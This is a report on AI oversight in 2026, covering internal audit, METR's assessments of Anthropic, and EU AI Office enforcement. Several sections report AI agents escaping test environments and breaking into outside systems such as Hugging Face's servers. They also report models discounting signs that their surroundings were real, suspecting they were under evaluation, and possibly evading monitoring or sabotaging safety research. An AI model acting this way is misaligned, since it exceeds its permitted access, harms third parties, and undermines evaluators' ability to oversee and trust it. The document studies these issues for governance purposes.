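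Some critics have lost trust in Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Mowshowitz accuses it of playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company to investors. But its prospectus did include a warning that normal companies do not give, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

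### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI developers lacked internal audit, a basic part of corporate governance. In the standard model, the people who build a product are the first line of defence, and the risk and compliance staff who support and challenge them are the second. Internal audit is the third line and tests whether the first two are doing their jobs.

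Schuett thought internal auditors could find safety practices that existed on paper but did not work. They could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, since directors otherwise hear mostly from the managers they oversee, and they could be a contact point for employees who want to report a problem. He acknowledged that audits add friction, that management can capture the auditors, and that the value of an audit depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices.

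The historical evidence on internal audit is mixed. Starling's internal auditors found significant gaps in its crime controls, but the board may not have been properly informed of them. ValuJet's audit of SabreTech missed the problems that led to the crash. Internal audits are useful only if they examine the right things and the board acts on the findings.

The European Union has since adopted much of Schuett's recommendation. Its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Under the Code, a company must make specific people responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring the most serious risks, and for providing assurance to the board that the measures work. An internal audit function, or something equivalent, should support the person responsible for assurance. The company must also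 give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not set a number or ratio for these resources, so it is hard to say when a company has broken this rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. It does not require internal audit, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

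The companies' safety policies fall short of Schuett's proposal. Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer from the 2023 version. It also provided for a channel for reporting breaches and a roughly annual outside review of compliance. OpenAI's 2025 policy relied on its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. These measures are useful, but the officer and the advisory group belong to the second line of defence, because they take part in the decisions that an internal auditor would check. An annual review is also infrequent for a company that releases a model every three months.

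Becoming a public company does not close this gap. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed in November 2026, proposed the same rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Under the usual US rules, Anthropic will also not have to report formally on its financial controls until its second annual report, in early 2028. That report will cover the reliability of its accounts, not the safety of its models.

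### Weak financial controls at AI suppliers

Fast growth has strained even ordinary accounting at some of the companies that supply AI developers. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, saw its revenue rise from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024. In its March 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls. It had too few qualified accounting staff, had not properly separated duties that different people should perform, and lacked effective controls over the computer systems behind its accounts. The company began hiring and improving its systems, but its quarterly reports during 2025 still listed the weaknesses as unresolved.

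Super Micro Computer, which builds servers for AI, had more serious trouble. Its revenue doubled to about $15 billion in the year to June 2024. That October its auditor, EY, resigned because it was no longer willing to be associated with the company's financial statements. A committee of the board found no evidence of fraud, but Super Micro reported material weaknesses in its financial controls for that year and the next, when revenue reached $22 billion.

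Both companies fit the pattern that Doyle and colleagues found among fast-growing firms. Super Micro also had accounting problems in the 2010s, before the AI boom, so growth does not fully explain its case.

These weaknesses show the value of a rule that forces a company to disclose when its controls are inadequate, though they have no direct bearing on the safety of AI models. Investors knew about CoreWeave's problems before they bought its shares, and could track whether it fixed them. AI developers have no comparable duty to disclose a material weakness in their safety controls. Such a rule would need an agreed standard for good safety controls, and accountants took decades to develop one for financial controls.

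### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

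Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

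The two companies were missing different controls. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier around their test, while Anthropic had no barrier in place and nobody checked for one before the tests began. Anthropic's case is very similar to the faulty setting in Starling's sanctions screening, which also went unnoticed because nobody tested it. Either mistake could happen at a company with enough staff. Automatically checking that a test environment cannot reach the internet is much simpler than evaluating a model, and someone with no AI expertise could audit whether the check ran.

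It is less clear how quickly anyone noticed the intrusions, because the disclosure dates do not show how long each one had gone undetected. Anthropic's first disclosure followed OpenAI's, and the other cases came out over the next six weeks. This timing would be consistent with Anthropic searching its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the original monitoring had missed these cases. The UK government's testers reported a separate case involving a Claude model, so Anthropic's own staff were not the only ones to find problems.

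Both companies disclosed what happened, and Anthropic also listed the incidents in its prospectus. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The models probably became capable enough to get into outside systems before the companies had treated their own tests as dangerous. The pace of growth at any one company seems less likely to be the main cause, because four developers with different cultures and rates of growth had the same kind of failure within a few months. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models.

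### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident led to a dispute inside OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three denied the claims in a published letter to three oversight and advisory bodies at OpenAI, including the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

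Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

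OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something he believes is part of his job, especially if the rules for talking to an outside evaluator are unclear. Companies also have good reasons to protect information about their models from thieves and competitors. But OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether the breach was serious, and the researchers have an interest in presenting it as minor.

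Whoever is right, the episode could weaken oversight. METR depended on OpenAI's staff to explain what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. If employees now think that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI never intended that. SB 53 might not protect these employees. It covers safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, and a private evaluator such as METR is neither.

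An internal audit unit could have reviewed the evidence independently of the managers whose work METR was investigating, and reported to the board before the dismissals. Instead, the researchers appealed to the safety committees after they had lost their jobs.

### Whether AI lets a small safety team oversee more

AI developers' answer to the shortage of safety staff is that AI can do much of the checking. Anthropic already uses AI models to screen users' requests and Claude's answers. No human team could read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so without automation almost none would be checked. Software also works at any hour and applies the same test to every conversation.

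But AI also speeds up the work that needs checking. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which cites a report by the Anthropic Institute, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems by June 2026, and a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also had 5.6 times as many employees in September 2026 as in November 2024. If the proportion of engineers stayed the same, the company was producing about 45 times as much code. Even if tools made each reviewer eight times as fast, the number of reviewers would have to grow as fast as the number of engineers to maintain coverage.

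The people who handle difficult cases can also become a bottleneck, as they did at Coinbase. Suppose a billion users each have one conversation a day, and the software flags one in 10,000 for human review. That makes 100,000 alerts a day. If a reviewer can judge 100 alerts a day properly, the company needs 1,000 reviewers. It could use another AI model to sort the alerts, but then it would need to know how often that model makes mistakes.

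The checker may also have the same blind spots as the system it checks. If Claude writes the code and a similar model reviews it, the review is not independent and catches less than its coverage suggests. Wirecard's overseers had this problem when they all relied on the same documents. A different company's model might make different mistakes, although most leading models learn from much of the same text.

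Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. Companies disclose even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not an admission that Anthropic's reviewers have already fallen behind, but it does conflict with the idea that better tools have solved the problem.

AI tools are therefore a good way to handle more users and more code, provided that people regularly test them on cases with known answers. Starling's breaches fell sharply after it began testing its controls every day. The tools handle new abilities less well, because someone first has to realise what to look for. At four developers, nobody had set up the monitoring software to detect that a routine test might end in a real break-in.

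## Outside evaluators and the tests they rely on

When a company uses its own models to check its own work, someone outside it needs to find out whether the checks work. The best-documented attempt is by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies do give it free tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use, and access to their models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

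### How tests wear out

Outside evaluators usually test a model by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. This works only while the model still fails a fair number of them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A later model can score at most 2.4 points higher, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, which means its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models.

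An evaluator using a saturated test can tell that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, but not how much more it can do. This is a serious limitation because the case for releasing a model often depends on the model being unable to do something dangerous.

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR still judged that it was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and it wanted more time, tests and information to answer confidently.

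Writing harder tests is slow and expensive. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. The blogger foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a horizon of 12 hours was already close to the most METR could measure, because longer tasks cost more to build and validate. Tasks eight times as long would each take a skilled person more than two working weeks. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, and at that rate models would catch up with even those tasks in only 21 months.

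By September, METR relied much more on what the company told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one Anthropic staff member. METR also had ten working days of access to the model and ran a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

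Developers run out of tests too. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Operating experience of this kind is useful, as nuclear regulators found, but it becomes available only after a model is released.

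### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave well because it suspects someone is testing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can read it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance not to.

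Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 such tests and sees no bad behaviour. If every run counts, she can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. If she counts only the 40 runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test, that limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing that down.

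A model that says it suspects it is being tested might have behaved just as well without the suspicion, but the test cannot show this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its argument about misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developers did not intend.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, as in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, when Claude models discounted signs that they were breaking into real systems.

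Tests are weaker evidence of what a model can do once models score near the maximum. Predictions of how a model will behave are also less certain if it may have recognized that it was being tested. An evaluator would learn more about both from records of ordinary work inside the company, such as what the models did when employees used them and whether research went faster, but only the developer has those records.

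### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used records of this kind to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use.

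Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
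| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, so one year brought nearly as much progress as two years had before. The figure is lower when METR includes other developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide.

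METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

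The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. In July, Kwa (2026) of METR argued from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI tools had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagreed with him about how to read such data.

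Epoch AI's public index provides a partial outside check. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR published, scored about six points above the index's trend, putting it roughly five months ahead. This supports the same conclusion, though one model is weak evidence.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, and partly a safety reason to anyone worried about the pace of AI, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

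METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody outside can give a second opinion on it, though ambiguous evidence is where one would be most useful.

Other METR work has involved much less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of how AI agents might slip out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, nothing that mattered to its conclusions had been redacted. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about most other risks, so outsiders may find this question especially hard to check.

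### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to a company report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that, according to the model's documentation, Argon reached neither of DeepMind's thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research.

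Both findings could be right. METR also found that AI still needed people for the most important work, and two companies can benefit to different degrees from similar tools. The two findings also used different indexes. But DeepMind was reporting on itself, and no outsider has published an assessment of its acceleration like the one METR did at Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, then called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Either AI's contribution changed quickly after October, or the 'speed-up' described by the company's leaders is not the same as the one measured in its report.

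### Two reviews of the August risk report

In August Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as they stood on 15 July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since February. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated.

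METR reviewed both sections. In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

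Akinai (2026), on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, sets out the reviewers' reasons. Anthropic had used a benchmark of how well models can act covertly to estimate whether they could get around its internal monitoring. The reviewers thought the benchmark was a poor proxy because it missed behaviour that later appeared in real incidents. Some of those incidents also weakened the report's argument that models were unlikely to behave badly only in particular circumstances.

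The reviewers had read a private version with examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After seeing these examples, they thought the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research was higher, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four of the items Anthropic had removed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

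*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the report said about how much AI was speeding up research. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

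Five days after this review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It cited what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

A conclusion that depends on models being weak also goes out of date as they improve. METR published its reviews 14 and 16 weeks after the July cut-off, and Anthropic had a newer model by then. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, 16 weeks now bring about as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

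### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access close to an employee's. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. An outsider who works inside a developer on these terms is called an embedded evaluator.

According to Akinai, the team has six people. Anthropic gave them company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. They can watch training and safeguards in operation instead of waiting for a finished model. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

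The team does not get customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic worries that design secrets could leak because METR also works with other developers. An enforceable contract separates the team's six members from the rest of METR. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since attackers stole METR's key for using public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

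METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it makes the final decision about what falls into them. METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, it could remove anything not already public.

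Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary, and no law requires it to keep METR, so the contract presumably determines how and when either side can leave.

Anthropic has other evaluators with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the biological and chemical section of the February report, asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, and broadly agreed with it. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work on evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic says it would prefer evaluators' funding to come from a pooled fund or from government in the long run, but neither source exists yet.

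### Whether METR is too small, too close and too weak

The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. KPMG's investigation of Wirecard took nearly forty times as many, if the staff worked full-time. Even the six embedded staff amount to only one for about every 880 Anthropic employees, and they have to follow a company that releases a model every few months.

But KPMG never got the decisive documents, and five inspectors found SabreTech's main faults within a week. A small team can do a lot if it sees the right records. Preparing records for an outside team can also lead a company to find problems itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems. It found a fourth only because it was gathering records for METR and noticed a set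 that its search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The November assessment would be hard to repeat, since a second team would need Anthropic's permission to see the same data.

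The objection that METR is too close to the companies has some merit. Anthropic offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Savings and loans used to hire away their best examiners, and an AI developer can presumably outbid a nonprofit just as easily. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Because METR advises the EU's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, its mistakes could spread to bodies that are supposed to be separate checks.

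However, METR takes no fee, unlike accounting firms, which are paid by the companies they audit, and its reviews of Anthropic include criticism. It has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported weaknesses. This doesn't rule out subtler pressure, because outsiders can't see whether METR decided to leave any criticisms out.

METR's lack of authority is a harder problem. METR cannot delay a release or demand a document. It can embarrass a developer, which may be enough when the developer is about to sell shares and wants a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

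METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have shown whether safety work was keeping up with the rest of the company. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, and METR could only tell its readers that this had happened.

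## Government AI bodies in the EU, the UK and the US

Unlike METR, the EU AI Office can demand documents from a developer and keep a model off the market. The office is part of the European Commission and has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The public bodies that test AI models in the UK and the US depend on developers' cooperation.

### From the 2021 draft to enforcement

Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act only after the Commission's 2021 draft, and the Act took effect in August 2024. Companies' duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission could not enforce these duties for another year, which gave companies time to adapt.

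Enforcement therefore began more than five years after the first draft and more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. On the trend described earlier, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen about 14 points during the one-year grace period alone.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must now document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control.

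The AI Office enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most of the AI systems that other companies build on the models. The national authorities are behind schedule. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to give the Commission a point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Gao. The delay affects frontier AI developers less than it affects the hospitals and employers that use AI, because the AI Office supervises the developers' models directly.

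### What the Office can demand, test and order

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the Office's main powers. The Office can require a company to hand over information and documents, and get access to a model to run its own tests. If it finds a problem, it can order the company to fix the problem or reduce the risk. Gao adds that it can also require a company to take a model off the market.

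The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $390 million, far more than the $1 million per violation in California's law. But OpenAI took in $390 million in less than four days in the third quarter of 2026, so an order to withdraw a model would probably worry the company more than a fine.

The power to demand evidence would solve METR's main problem, but the Office still has to judge what it receives. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test. When OpenAI measured the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, it cautiously counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a safer-looking result for an identical model.

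OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model because it considered the model's underlying alignment the main safeguard. To object to a decision like that, the Office would need its own view of how much monitoring is enough.

The EU's AI Office can get some outside help. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. The Office also runs a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with METR, a private evaluator, some employees may find an official channel safer.

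### The Office's staff

The AI Office's safety unit hardly grew in the months around the start of enforcement, though counts of the Office's staff differ slightly. In June 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the unit responsible for AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. Two days later a Commission official said the unit had 38 staff and the whole Office 145 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In September the *New York Times* reported about 40 in the unit, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

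A second unit, with 34 people, handles regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office in 2027, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 should become available across the two units. That would enlarge the units by more than half in a year, a much faster increase than the Atomic Energy Commission managed in the 1960s. But the posts depend on the EU's annual budget, whereas the FDA can hire drug reviewers with user fees that rise with its workload.

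The Office also has to fill the posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the UK institute in one year.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The team would have to grow by roughly 45% a year to reach that size by mid-2030. If its work doubled every year over that period, each person would still have about three and a half times as much to do as in 2026.

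The Office needs far fewer people if it concentrates on the companies with the most dangerous models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for stronger enforcement, told Soares that it should do so. If it focused on ten developers, the safety unit would have about four people for each, compared with the six METR staff who work inside Anthropic alone. Four people could read a risk report carefully and ask good questions, but they would struggle to repeat the developer's tests on every new model.

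AI Founders expects the Office to act on complaints and tips instead of checking companies systematically. This is a sensible use of a small staff when someone outside the company can see the harm. It works less well for what happens inside a developer, where usually only employees could complain.

### The first four months

The Office faced its first test in July, before it had any powers, when OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

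On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected developers to have their documents ready. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about how they handle the largest risks.

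OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen described the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. They dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

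On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) was more cautious, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

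### Whether the law covers testing before release

The investigations may depend on a gap in the AI Act, because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. The Act exempts research, and according to Uuk, the *New York Times* found that it also generally exempts testing before a model's release. That exemption makes sense for most products, because a prototype that stays in the laboratory cannot hurt a customer.

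Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption put these tests beyond the Office's reach. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case against a company would then rest on how it prepared for the danger, which the Act regulates for the most powerful models. It is unclear whether that duty applies to a model the company has not yet released.

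Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-ins as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that model, the company would find it harder to rely on an exemption for unreleased models. The Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU. If they did, that would presumably strengthen its case for acting.

If the lawyers are right, more staff would not solve the problem. Developers' most capable systems are often unreleased, and the Office would have no authority over the tests in which those systems first show dangerous abilities. BaFin had a similar problem at Wirecard, where it supervised only the group's bank.

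### A late start or a failing regulator

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, told a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast change in AI and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. His criticism has some support under Liu's standard, which counts only formal steps as decisions. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal review or changed any obligation in response.

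But the Office was quick compared with other regulators. The FCA took 32 months to restrict Monzo after its first warning, and the FDA took almost five years to decide on Juul. The AI Office asked its first compulsory questions within three weeks of getting its powers and may open its first investigations after about five months. Most of the delay came earlier, while lawmakers wrote the Act and then gave companies a year to adapt. More staff at the Office would not have shortened either period.

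The EU AI Office got its powers late, and its record so far looks more like a quick start than a failure. But asking questions is the easier part of its job. The Office has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model well enough to contradict the developer, and the Commission has not yet shown that it will impose a penalty that a large American company would object to.

Political pressure could weaken enforcement even if the Office does its work well. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The *New York Times* found that the Commission's leaders were undecided about regulating AI more strictly, given the possible disadvantage if other countries did not follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members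 of the European Parliament signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers fully, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Touzet expects the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

The Commission defends its capacity and its approach. In her June reply, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports their work. She added that requests for information, and where necessary access to models, would become mandatory in August. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. At a conference in the autumn, Virkkunen argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

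These are reasonable answers to the charge that the Office lacks skill, but they do not show that about 40 skilled people are enough. The Commission has asked for more posts, which it says the Office needs to carry out its new enforcement tasks efficiently, so it also seems to think that the current staff is too small.

### The UK AI Security Institute

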